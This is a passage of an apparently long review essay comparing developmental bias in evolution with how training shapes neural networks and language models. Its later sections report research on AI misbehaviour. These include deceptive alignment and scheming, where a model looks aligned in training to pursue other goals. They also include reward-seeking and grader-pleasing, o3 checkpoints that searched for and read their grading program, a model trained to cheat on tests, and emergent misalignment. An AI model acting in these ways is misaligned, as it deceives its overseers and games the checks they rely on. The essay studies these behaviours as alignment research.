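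The main objection is that large models train on far more than one picture. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might find it easier to learn symmetry once than to learn each half of each skull. Kumar and colleagues take this possibility seriously. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the sum wrong when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right with any kind of item. Kumar and colleagues reply that GPT-4 may have learned more separate rules rather than one general rule, and that data will always be scarce on subjects at the edge of what people know. GPT-4's correct answers fit either explanation, so settling the matter would require looking inside the models. Training a network to draw many skulls would also help.

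Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference matters for later training. They trained each network on only part of its picture, for example to open and then close the skull's mouth, and repeated this 30 times. The rest of the picture deteriorated much less in the bred networks. When they painted a cross on one side of the skull, which didn't suit the bred network's structure, both kinds of network deteriorated badly. Adding spare units to the bred networks also increased the damage.

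They then trained new networks with an extra term in the loss that encouraged them to treat pixels as similar when the bred network did. These networks forgot less than ordinary trained ones in three of the four tests that suited the bred networks. This is fairly good evidence that internal organisation affects forgetting, though Lehman and Stanley helped propose the original idea, and the networks draw only simple pictures. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, instead attribute forgetting to the loss for a new task, which doesn't reward the network for keeping what it knew. The two explanations are compatible, since a network's organisation determines how much a change made for one purpose disturbs everything else.

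The extra term needs a well-organised network to imitate, and for most tasks nobody has one. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) propose training a network so that a second network can easily compress its internal activity. They intend this as a more general way to get the same organisation.

### Reinforcement learning as selection

Developers often train language models further with *reinforcement learning* on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This resembles evolution more than ordinary training does, because producing variants and selecting them are separate steps. Reinforcement learning therefore can't reward a correct answer until the model produces one.

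The usual method makes this limit explicit. It rewards attempt i according to its *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε)

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of these marks within the group of attempts, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of eight attempts more than 99% of the time.

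Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems or only makes existing solutions more frequent. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt than the pretrained *base models* they came from, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts.

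An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

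Lucky guesses don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was similar in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems it solved.

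Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report that a different procedure does extend this range. They had the model attempt each problem 256 times to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, three rounds of this procedure raised the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

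This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself because the model also had the teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can add new abilities. But there were only 20 solutions per round, and reinforcement learning may have helped the model apply them more widely. Cai and colleagues also cite studies with more favourable results for reinforcement learning alone, including one in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

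The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no correct solution is strictly impossible. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, so it finds the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately, it might raise the success rate per step to 90%, and the model would then solve the full problem about 35% of the time. Training would have put the complete solution within practical reach, using only steps that the base model could already get right some of the time.

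Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the training they studied mostly made existing solutions more frequent. This doesn't show that the base model sets a fixed limit, because selection changes the starting point for the next round of variation, as it does in evolution. How far training can go beyond the base model depends on whether there are intermediate problems the model sometimes solves, and whether training preserves enough variety in the model's attempts.

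### Tools that make research easier to vary

Kaznatcheev and Kording apply the idea of evolvability to the research field instead of to a single model. In their scheme, the evolving population consists of the algorithms that researchers publish. Each year's conference papers differ from one another, reuse features of earlier papers, and influence later ones to different degrees. Development includes writing the code as well as training the network.

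All the parts of this process have to fit together, so it is hard to change just one. Kaznatcheev and Kording argue that several important inventions removed this constraint, just as adaptable blood vessels let a finger become longer without a separate change to its blood supply. Neural networks are one example, because a small change to a network's weights usually alters its behaviour only slightly, whereas a small change to an ordinary computer program often breaks it.

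*Backpropagation*, the standard method of calculating the slope of the loss for every weight, makes it easier to change a network's design. When a researcher adds a layer, training adjusts the other weights automatically, whereas without backpropagation the researcher might have to readjust them by trial and error. Other programs choose settings that researchers once chose by hand, such as the step size and the number of units. Software that calculates the slopes for any new design also saves researchers from deriving the formulas themselves.

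This plausibly explains why researchers can try new designs so quickly. It explains less well why the designs succeed, since a tool can get a design to run without making it good. Researchers also choose their changes with a purpose, whereas mutations are blind. Kaznatcheev and Kording acknowledge that new ideas in the field don't seem random, and that nobody has identified what corresponds to genes. The comparison also suggests a risk they do not emphasise, which is that if the tools make some designs much easier to try than others, the field may neglect good designs that do not suit gradient descent.

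## Is developmental bias a cause of evolution?

Nearly all biologists accept that development produces some variants more often than others. They disagree about whether this makes development a cause of evolution alongside selection, or only one of the conditions under which selection works. Since about 2010, the question has been part of a wider dispute over whether evolutionary theory needs to be replaced or enlarged by an *extended evolutionary synthesis*.

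### Proximate and ultimate causes

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished *proximate* causes, which explain how something works in an individual, from *ultimate* causes, which explain why it evolved. For example, the proximate cause of a warbler's flight south in autumn may be the shortening days. The ultimate cause is that warblers that stayed behind starved for lack of insects, so selection favoured those that left.

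Mayr counted development as a proximate cause, and in 1994 he called attempts to treat it as an evolutionary one "hopelessly mixed up". The geneticist Bruce Wallace had argued in 1986 that the problems of how an individual develops are unrelated to those of how organisms evolve.

Mayr's distinction is useful, but it does not settle whether developmental bias is a cause of evolution. The way an embryo grows is a proximate cause of that animal's form. If the same way of growing means that far more mutations lengthen the legs than shorten them, it also affects which variants selection can act on in later generations. Whether that changes the course of evolution depends on what happens in populations.

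### The case for an extended synthesis

The *modern synthesis* is the version of neo-Darwinism that biologists worked out in the 1930s and 1940s. Its critics were slow to agree on an alternative. In *More on how and why*, a 2013 reply to commentators, a group of these critics admitted that the various calls for change looked more like "a disorganized protest movement" than an alternative government.

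A year later, the journal *Nature* published two opposing essays under the title *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* Kevin Laland and colleagues answered "yes, urgently". They argued that four things standard theory treats only as results of evolution are also causes of it: developmental bias, plasticity, the ways organisms change their environments, and inheritance by routes other than genes.

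Laland and colleagues say standard theory mentions developmental bias only as a constraint, which can explain why an adaptation is absent but never why one is present. They think development also helps explain the adaptations that exist. Their main example is the cichlid fishes of Lake Malawi and Lake Tanganyika in Africa. The Malawi cichlids are more closely related to one another than to the Tanganyika cichlids, but each lake has species with fleshy lips, species with bulging foreheads and species with short, strong lower jaws. Laland and colleagues think it would be an extraordinary coincidence if variants of every kind were available and selection still favored the same forms in both lakes. They think it more likely that development readily produces these forms and that selection then favored them.

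*Developmental bias and evolution*, Uller's summary of a 2018 paper with Laland and others, also gives selection and development joint credit. It suggests that their combined effect may help explain why eyes and hearts have evolved repeatedly using similar genes.

The cichlids are weaker evidence for developmental bias than they look. The chance that two lineages independently take the same step is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible steps. With ten equally likely steps, it is 10%. If one step has a probability of 70% and the other nine share the rest equally, it is about 50%. Development could make one step that likely, but so could selection, if a short, strong jaw is better for scraping algae off rocks in both lakes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how often each form arises before selection acts on it.

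### The case that standard theory is enough

Wray, Hoekstra and colleagues, who wrote the opposing essay, agree that all four phenomena matter and say they study them themselves. They object to singling these out from a long list of interesting topics and giving them a new name. In their view, evolution consists of selection, drift, mutation, recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) and the movement of genes between populations. They call developmental bias an "add-on" that can alter the process in some circumstances but is not essential to it. They accept that development influences the range of traits available to selection, but think there is too little evidence to judge how much this has affected adaptation.

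According to Zimmer, in *Scientists seek to update evolution*, the evolutionary biologist Douglas Futuyma said at a Royal Society meeting in 2016 that the founders of the modern synthesis had discussed these ideas more than 50 years earlier. Futuyma also suggested that the appeal of an extended synthesis was emotional. In a 2017 paper, he added that the founders knew development affects which variants mutation can produce.

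In *The sources of adaptive variation*, Charlesworth, Barton and Charlesworth (2017) agree that calling mutations random never implied that every change of form is equally likely. This answers Salazar-Ciudad's complaint about the expectation that variation is isotropic, or equally likely in every direction, but the complaint still applies to biologists who treat selection as the only source of direction in evolution.

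The two sides are arguing about several questions. Whether developmental bias changes the outcome of evolution and whether past selection produced that bias are empirical questions. Whether bias explains adaptation depends partly on evidence and partly on what one wants explained. Whether the theory needs a new name is not an empirical question.

### Is mutation too weak to direct evolution?

The traditional reason for thinking that bias cannot change the outcome goes back to the population geneticists Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane. They treated mutation as a pressure that slowly converts one version of a gene into another, and compared it with the pressure of selection. Suppose that mutation produces a harmful version in one birth in a million, and that this version reduces the number of offspring by 1%. The two pressures balance when the harmful version's frequency is

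0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Even without any opposition from selection, mutation at this rate would take about 700,000 generations to convert half the population.

Selection, by contrast, can be effective even when it is very weak. Charlesworth and colleagues cite Fisher's result that selection starts to outweigh chance when a mutation's advantage is about one divided by the effective size of the population. If the effective size is 10,000, an advantage of about 0.01% is enough.

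This argument made even sympathetic biologists hesitate. According to *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, the 1985 paper that defined developmental constraint advised "extreme caution" before attributing evolutionary trends to constraints. In 1993 Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman complained that supporters of developmental constraint had never explained how a developmental bias could overcome selection.

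### The variant that arrives first

In 2001, Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus explained how a bias in which variants arise can affect evolution without overpowering selection. A beneficial variant has to arise before selection can favour it, and the bias acts at this earlier stage. Biologists now call this effect *arrival bias*. The traditional argument leaves out this stage because it starts with the competing versions of a gene already in the population, where mutation and selection push their frequencies in opposite directions.

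Even a beneficial mutation usually disappears, because its first few carriers may happen to leave no offspring. If it raises the number of offspring by a small fraction s, its chance of eventually spreading to the whole population is about 2s. A population in which the variant arises at a rate μ per birth therefore acquires it at a rate proportional to μ × s. If beneficial mutations are so rare that one usually spreads before the next successful one arises, the odds that variant A wins rather than variant B are

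(μ_A/μ_B) × (s_A/s_B)

Consider a population with 1,000 births per generation. Variant A arises once in a million births and raises the number of offspring by 5%. Variant B arises once in ten million births and raises it by 10%. A appears about once every 1,000 generations and succeeds one time in ten, so the population waits about 10,000 generations for a successful A. B appears once every 10,000 generations and succeeds one time in five, which makes the wait about 50,000 generations. The odds are

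10 × ½ = 5

to one in favour of A. The variant that is half as beneficial wins about five times in six. Spreading takes only a few hundred generations, so B seldom arises in time to stop it.

Selection is strong throughout this example. Without it, either mutation would have had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking over. Even so, a tenfold difference in how often two variants arise affects which one is likely to take over as much as a tenfold difference in their benefits.

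If a single further mutation can turn A into B, B will eventually replace A, though in such a small population this would take on the order of 100,000 generations. If B no longer improves on A once A's other effects are in place, the population stays on the lower peak. As with the biased variation in Lande's equation, the lasting effect depends largely on whether the landscape has more than one peak.

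### Why the effect fades

In a population with a billion births each generation, mutation produces about 1,000 new copies of A and 100 of B per generation. Both variants arise without delay, so they compete directly.

Suppose A starts with ten times as many copies as B. The ratio of B to A grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05, or about 4.8%, each generation. Without further mutations, B catches up after about 50 generations and outnumbers A by about 100 to one after 150. The fitter variant now wins almost every time, and the bias gives A only a temporary lead.

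The same is true of a small population that already contains plenty of both variants when the environment changes. Fisher and Haldane's conclusion is roughly right for this case, but they mistakenly applied it to populations in which the variants had not yet arisen.

The effect may persist even in large populations if the possible improvements never run out. In a 2020 model by Kevin Gomez and colleagues, a population could keep improving in two traits indefinitely. Mutations that improved one trait were more frequent but less beneficial than those that improved the other. The bias still affected evolution when many beneficial mutations competed at once, because the fittest individuals always included some with the more frequent kind of mutation.

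### Evidence from microbes

The best tests change the mutation rates and keep selection the same. In 2015 Alejandro Couce and colleagues repeatedly evolved resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime in three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Two of the strains had defects in DNA repair that made particular kinds of mutation more common. In each of these two strains, most of the resistance mutations were of the kinds its defect made more common.

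James Horton and colleagues (2021) ran an even cleaner experiment on *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a soil bacterium. They started with two strains that could no longer swim. One regained movement through exactly the same change in a single gene more than 95% of the time, while the other used various changes in several genes. The first strain had a *mutational hotspot*, a stretch of DNA that mutates unusually often.

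The researchers removed the hotspot from the first strain and added it to the second by changing DNA letters that do not affect the protein. The first strain then evolved by various routes, and the second evolved through the hotspot mutation 80% of the time. Since the protein was the same with or without the hotspot, a difference in the mutation's benefit is very unlikely to explain the result.

Hotspots and faulty DNA repair are extreme cases. In 2022 Alejandro Cano and colleagues asked how much ordinary differences in mutation rate matter, using thousands of adaptive changes in the proteins of *E. coli*, baker's yeast and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. They assumed that the expected number of changes of a given type is proportional to

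f × μ^β

where f is how often the starting sequence occurs, μ is the rate of the mutation and β measures the influence of mutation on adaptation. If β is 0, mutation rates make no difference. If it is 1, a mutation that occurs twice as often contributes twice as many adaptive changes. In simulations, β was close to 1 when beneficial mutations were scarce and fell towards 0 as they became plentiful.

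β was close to 1 for all three species. The model predicted the changes much better in some species than in others, so mutation rates are far from the whole explanation. But they clearly influence which adaptations evolve, even when they differ only modestly.

Later work supports the same conclusion. A population that has long adapted through its most frequent kinds of mutation should have used up more of the improvements they can provide. In 2023 Mrudula Sane and colleagues reported that changing which mutations are common can give bacteria better access to beneficial ones.

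### From proteins to bodies

These experiments concern biases in how DNA mutates, whereas developmental bias concerns what mutations do to the body. The difference doesn't matter for Yampolsky and Stoltzfus's argument, as the genetic code shows. Cells read DNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one of the amino acids that make up proteins. The triplet ATG specifies methionine. Three single-letter changes to it lead to isoleucine, two lead to leucine and one leads to valine. Even if all these changes are equally likely, isoleucine arises three times as often as valine. The bias comes from the rule that connects genotype to phenotype, as with the spined tails earlier, and development could bias the shape of a limb in the same way.

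Developmental bias can be a cause of evolution in simulations. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) studied *biomorphs*, branching figures generated by a program Richard Dawkins wrote to demonstrate the power of selection. Random mutations produced some figures many orders of magnitude more often than others. In simulated populations, moderately fit figures that arose often could prevail even though rarer, fitter ones were possible.

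Some evidence from nature falls between the scales of single mutations and whole bodies. Dingle and colleagues mention reports that the frequencies of certain RNA and protein shapes in nature can be predicted from how often random sequences produce them. But these shapes are much simpler than a skull or a leg.

Whether real bodies evolve this way is much less certain. Most bodily traits depend on many genes with small effects, so populations usually contain a lot of heritable variation in those traits. Charlesworth and colleagues point out that breeders have used such variation to produce dog and pigeon breeds that often differ as much as separate genera do. They conclude that the pace of long-term evolution probably depends more on environmental change than on the supply of mutations. If so, most bodily evolution would resemble that of the large population in the example, where the effect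 of arrival bias fades.

This is a good reason not to extend the results from microbes to animals without further evidence. But developmental bias could still affect bodies even when variation is plentiful, as the butterflies' eyespot colours suggested. The evidence from fly wings leaves the question open.

A direct test would need to know how often an organism's mutations produce each of several forms, the fitness of each form, and many independent lineages that could have evolved any of them. Researchers have all three for some bacteria, but rarely for animals.

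### Does bias explain adaptation?

If bias does change the outcome, it explains why a population has one adaptation instead of another (in the example, A instead of B). It doesn't explain why the population has become better suited to its environment, because A arose without regard to its benefits and then spread by selection. Wray, Hoekstra and colleagues are interested mainly in how fitness increases, and Laland and colleagues in why particular forms evolve. Much of what the two groups say is compatible once these questions are distinguished. Amundson had already pointed to the same misunderstanding in distinguishing constraints on adaptation from constraints on form.

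Some advocates make the stronger claim that development tends to produce useful variants. Charlesworth and colleagues reasonably require evidence that such a bias significantly affects the outcome, beyond what selection acting on random variation would have achieved. They doubt that any evidence meets this standard, since most mutations with noticeable effects are harmful.

That fact alone does not refute the claim. Even if 99% of such mutations are harmful, development may still have raised the useful share from one in 10,000 to one in 100. But it is a reason not to describe variation as generally well adapted, and nobody knows what the share would be under some other kind of development. Arrival bias is easier to defend because it requires only that some variants arise more often than others, whether or not they are useful.

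### Did selection produce the bias?

Uller thinks past selection can shape development the way the models of evolution as learning suggest, but the evidence from living organisms is mixed. Rohner and Berger favour such an explanation for fly wings but acknowledge that it remains controversial.

Charlesworth and colleagues explain some of the supposed examples differently. The protein Hsp90, for instance, helps other proteins fold correctly. When stress disrupts it, normally hidden differences between individuals appear, and some biologists have suggested that Hsp90 evolved because it releases useful variation at difficult times. Charlesworth and colleagues think it more likely that Hsp90 evolved to prevent harmful variation and that the release is a breakdown of that function.

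Charlesworth and colleagues accept that selection has sometimes produced special ways of generating variation. The bacterium that causes Lyme disease carries a set of similar genes for a surface protein and copies pieces of them into the one active gene. This keeps changing the protein, which helps the bacterium evade its host's antibodies. The spare genes differ most in the stretches that code for the parts of the protein antibodies attack. They maintain that selection can adjust the amount of variation without biasing it towards beneficial variants. The Lyme bacterium seems to be a partial exception, because selection has concentrated the changes where they are most likely to help, even though no individual change is aimed at a particular antibody.

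Predicting how a population will evolve requires knowing about a developmental bias as well as current selection, whether or not past selection produced the bias. If it did, a critic could attribute the bias's effects entirely to selection. But that selection acted in earlier environments, and the bias may now favour a form that is not the fittest one available.

### Does the theory need a new name?

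Advocates differ about how much they want to change. In the Royal Society's *Redefining evolutionary biology* (2015), an interview about *The extended evolutionary synthesis* (2015), Laland said that the new framework does not replace traditional thinking and that researchers can use the two side by side. Müller (2017), in *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary*, goes further, arguing that the new framework differs from standard theory in its core logic and in what it can predict.

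Experiments can test any new predictions a theory makes, but they cannot settle what to call the theory. Thomas Dickins and Robert Barton asked for new predictions in 2013, which seems a fair demand of anyone proposing a new framework. *The extended evolutionary synthesis* was partly an attempt to meet that demand.

The dispute over the name continues. *Evolving a Field*, published in January 2026, describes the modern synthesis as the start of an "ongoing synthesis" that has kept incorporating new ideas. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, a review published the following month, treats the extended synthesis as a broadening of evolutionary theory but also discusses whether the evidence justifies calling it a new paradigm.

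One can also think that bias matters a great deal and still not want a new synthesis. Stoltzfus, for example, helped develop the theory of arrival bias, but argues in *Why we don't want another "Synthesis"* that evolutionary biology cannot have a single master theory and does not need one.

The history of arrival bias partly supports both sides. The theory uses only mutation rates and mutations' chances of spreading, which were already part of population genetics, so the critics are right that standard tools can handle bias. But those tools existed for decades before Yampolsky and Stoltzfus applied them to the problem, and during that time many biologists dismissed bias with an argument that does not apply to populations waiting for new mutations.

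## Can reachability predict which motives a trained model will have?

Natural selection favours neither of two equally fit variants, so which one spreads depends on chance and on how often each arises. AI safety researchers worry about a similar case in training. A model might behave well because it shares its developers' aims, or because good behaviour during training helps it pursue some other aim later. If both kinds of model get the same score, the loss favours neither, and the result depends on which one training reaches more easily.

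*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's motivations as a description of its behaviour that helps people predict what it will do, so a motive in this sense need not involve feelings.

Some wrong motives are easy to expose. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a video-game agent that learned to run to the right instead of to the coin its developers rewarded it for reaching. Developers can correct this by moving the coin during training. But that remedy may fail if a model works out what its *grader* (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward, because such a model adjusts to each new test and keeps scoring well.

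### Does the route matter?

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) calls a model deceptively aligned if it tries to look aligned during training because this serves another goal. Since researchers understand the biases of training poorly, Hubinger considers two cases separately. Training may be strongly *path-dependent*, so that the final model depends on what it happened to learn first, or it may produce much the same model regardless of the order in which it learns things.

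*Distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* explains that, in the path-dependent case, the model soon acquires a proxy goal that only roughly matches the intended one. Training then improves both the proxy and the model's knowledge of the world. Hubinger worries that the model may learn how its training works while the proxy is still wrong. If the proxy has become a long-term goal, the model has a reason to perform well so that training doesn't change it. The proxy then no longer affects the score, so training stops correcting it.

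The same reasoning about order can also support the conclusion that deceptive alignment is unlikely. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that a model must pursue goals, care about the distant future and understand its situation before it has any reason to deceive. A pretrained language model knows a lot about what people want before developers train it to pursue goals, so training could give it the intended goal before it meets all three conditions. Experiments on checkpoints could test which comes first, but only with a reliable way to detect a model's goals.

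Hubinger argues that if the route training takes doesn't affect the result, a bias towards simplicity would favour deception. An aligned model needs a goal that matches its developers' wishes, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have a very simple goal and use its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want to see. However, the saving in complexity may be small, because the model must still locate those wishes within its knowledge to act on them. A bias towards short computations would also count against deception, because a deceptive model has to reason from its own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger nevertheless thinks deception is likely whether or not the route matters.

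### Counting motives

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely a model is to perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls *scheming*. He puts the most weight on the argument that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to seek power, and so to behave well until it can get it, whereas relatively few goals match what developers intend.

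Carlsmith gives less weight to simplicity. A model that already represents a million possible goals needs only about 20 bits to single one out, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The number of bits a simpler goal could remove is therefore tiny compared with the size of the network. But if each extra bit halved a solution's share of weight space, a solution that needed five fewer bits would be 32 times as common, so the argument depends on how strong the bias toward simplicity is.

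He also considers two routes to scheming. A long-term goal might arise by accident and lead to scheming once the model understands its situation. Or training might create such a goal because scheming improves the score. The second route is harder for gradient descent, because each small step towards scheming would have to lower the loss.

In 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on varied, long tasks. The figure is a personal judgement and doesn't come from observed training runs.

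Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Far more functions fit only the training data than fit both the training data and new data, yet training usually finds one that fits both. We therefore can't predict the result of training from the number of possible solutions unless we also know how strongly training favours each one. *Counting arguments in AI safety* likewise describes such arguments as assuming that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

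Suppose there are 1,000 scheming solutions and one aligned solution. If training is equally likely to reach each of them, scheming is almost certain. If training is 10,000 times as likely to reach the aligned solution as any given scheming one, the odds are ten to one against scheming.

Hubinger replied that the count should cover weight settings rather than functions. Simple functions take up more of weight space, so counting this way correctly predicts that networks generalise. This defends counting as a method, but it doesn't establish that training is likely to produce scheming models, because nobody has measured how much of weight space they occupy. Randomly drawn networks also often generalise worse than trained ones, so even an accurate count would leave out the effect of the training procedure.

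Another reply is that engineers had to learn how to prevent over-fitting. They could detect it by testing a network on data it had not seen, but a schemer that recognises a test would pass it. This is a good reason not to be reassured by the success of ordinary training, but it isn't evidence that training favours scheming. Belrose and Pope's objection to a bare count still holds, though it gives no reason to think scheming unlikely either.

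*The behavioral selection model* predicts motives from how much a pattern of reasoning leads to behaviour that makes training keep that pattern, and from how likely the pattern was to begin with, rather than just counting possible motives. The first factor corresponds roughly to selection and the second to developmental bias. One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model. An agent that wants to write good code and one that wants a high reward may both do well, so the reward alone does not determine which one training produces.

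### A broad change that is easier than a narrow one

The clearest evidence of such a bias comes from fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code, a result the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did.

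In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but this model did not become broadly misaligned. The effect of training therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the code, not only on the code itself.

The loss concerned only code, so a model could have lowered it by learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why this did not happen, mainly by training smaller models to give bad medical advice. These models gave misaligned answers on other subjects up to 40% of the time. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine, training produced a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Training can therefore reach the narrow solution.

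For a given size of change to the weights, the broad solution had a lower loss on the medical examples than the narrow one. Random disturbances to the weights also raised the broad solution's loss less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, it drifted towards the broad solution.

The last result is good evidence of a bias that did not come from the training examples, since the model was already giving the bad medical advice the examples were training it to give. The first comparison is less clear, because a larger narrow change might fit the examples just as well. Together, they suggest that pretraining had made a general change of character easier than a change confined to one subject. This bias resembles a population's line of least resistance.

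Emergent misalignment differs from scheming because these models misbehaved openly, whether or not anyone was watching. The experiments show that small fine-tuning sets can produce motives that nobody selected for, but the experiments don't estimate how easily training reaches a motive that stays hidden.

### Traits that spread along with reward

In reinforcement learning, a trait can also spread because it tends to accompany success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how much of a trait an output shows, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score for any given output stays fixed, the average level of the trait, T, changes by

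ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance. Suppose that half of a model's answers contain flattery. If a step makes each of these 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, and flattery rises from 50% to 55% of answers. If no answer contains flattery, the covariance is zero and flattery cannot spread.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and its reward depended only on whether its own answer was correct. When the suggestions were correct at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests.

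This habit earned more reward than guessing, which would be right only a quarter of the time with four options. But doing the sums correctly would have earned even more. The model had to reply with a single letter, so it may not have been able to do them reliably. If it could, training settled on a habit that was easy to reach and missed a better solution. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

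The equation's accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. It holds for any change in probabilities, because ω measures the update's effect regardless of its cause. A large covariance can mean that the trait earned reward, or that changing the weights to favour one output also changed the probabilities of others.

### Do models learn to please their graders?

Højmark and colleagues studied *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies write in the style they associate with the grader, the model is reward-seeking.

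The tests had to put the grader in conflict with someone else, because when early versions described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. The researchers also checked the final method on three models they had trained to please a known party. In a test on short programs, it identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly favoured the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Its preferences changed much less when the documents put users in conflict with the leadership, or either of them in conflict with European law.

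In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise and completing a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, depending on what the documents said about the grader.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected the late model's behaviour more, at least on tasks of this kind. It doesn't show that gradient descent is biased towards reward-seeking, because the reward itself favours following the grader wherever the grader's judgement differs from what developers want. Some intermediate o3 checkpoints searched for the grading program and read it, which could have increased their reward during training.

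The influence of reward is clearer in another of their experiments. They tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that had been trained to cheat on its tests. Its average shift in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The result shows that a motive can spread from rewarded behaviour to other tasks. It doesn't show that the motive would have arisen without the reward, because the training rewarded cheating.

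Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the increase. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the model or the details of its training.

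### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a more general explanation in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

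A calculation with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a training run makes 200 updates, each of which makes a successful strategy 5% more common. At the start, each habit that suits only one environment is 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. With a single environment, the local habit and reward-seeking both receive all 200 updates, so the habit keeps its lead. With ten environments, each local habit receives only 20 updates and becomes about 2.7 times as common as it was. Reward-seeking works in every environment, so it still receives all 200 updates and becomes about 17,000 times as common as it was. It is then about 6.5 times as common as each local habit.

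Reward-seeking wins out here even though it never earns more reward on a task than the local habit. Its advantage comes from updates in one environment carrying over to the others, which depends on the network and the training procedure. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. In both cases, the advantage would disappear if a model learned to please the grader separately in each environment, because the updates would not carry over.

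Even an accurate prediction of this kind would not identify a single motive. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of several motives that do well in training for similar reasons. For example, one model might seek a high reward for a whole attempt at a task, while another seeks the credit that training assigns to each action. The two models could behave alike in training but differently afterwards.

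### Can the same training produce different motives?

If small early differences grow during training, the starting model may matter as much as the reward. The research group Geodesic describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. They arise even in a very simple learner that chooses among a few strategies, with one adjustable weight for each. If the probability of strategy i is proportional to e^θᵢ, gradient ascent on the average reward changes its weight at the rate

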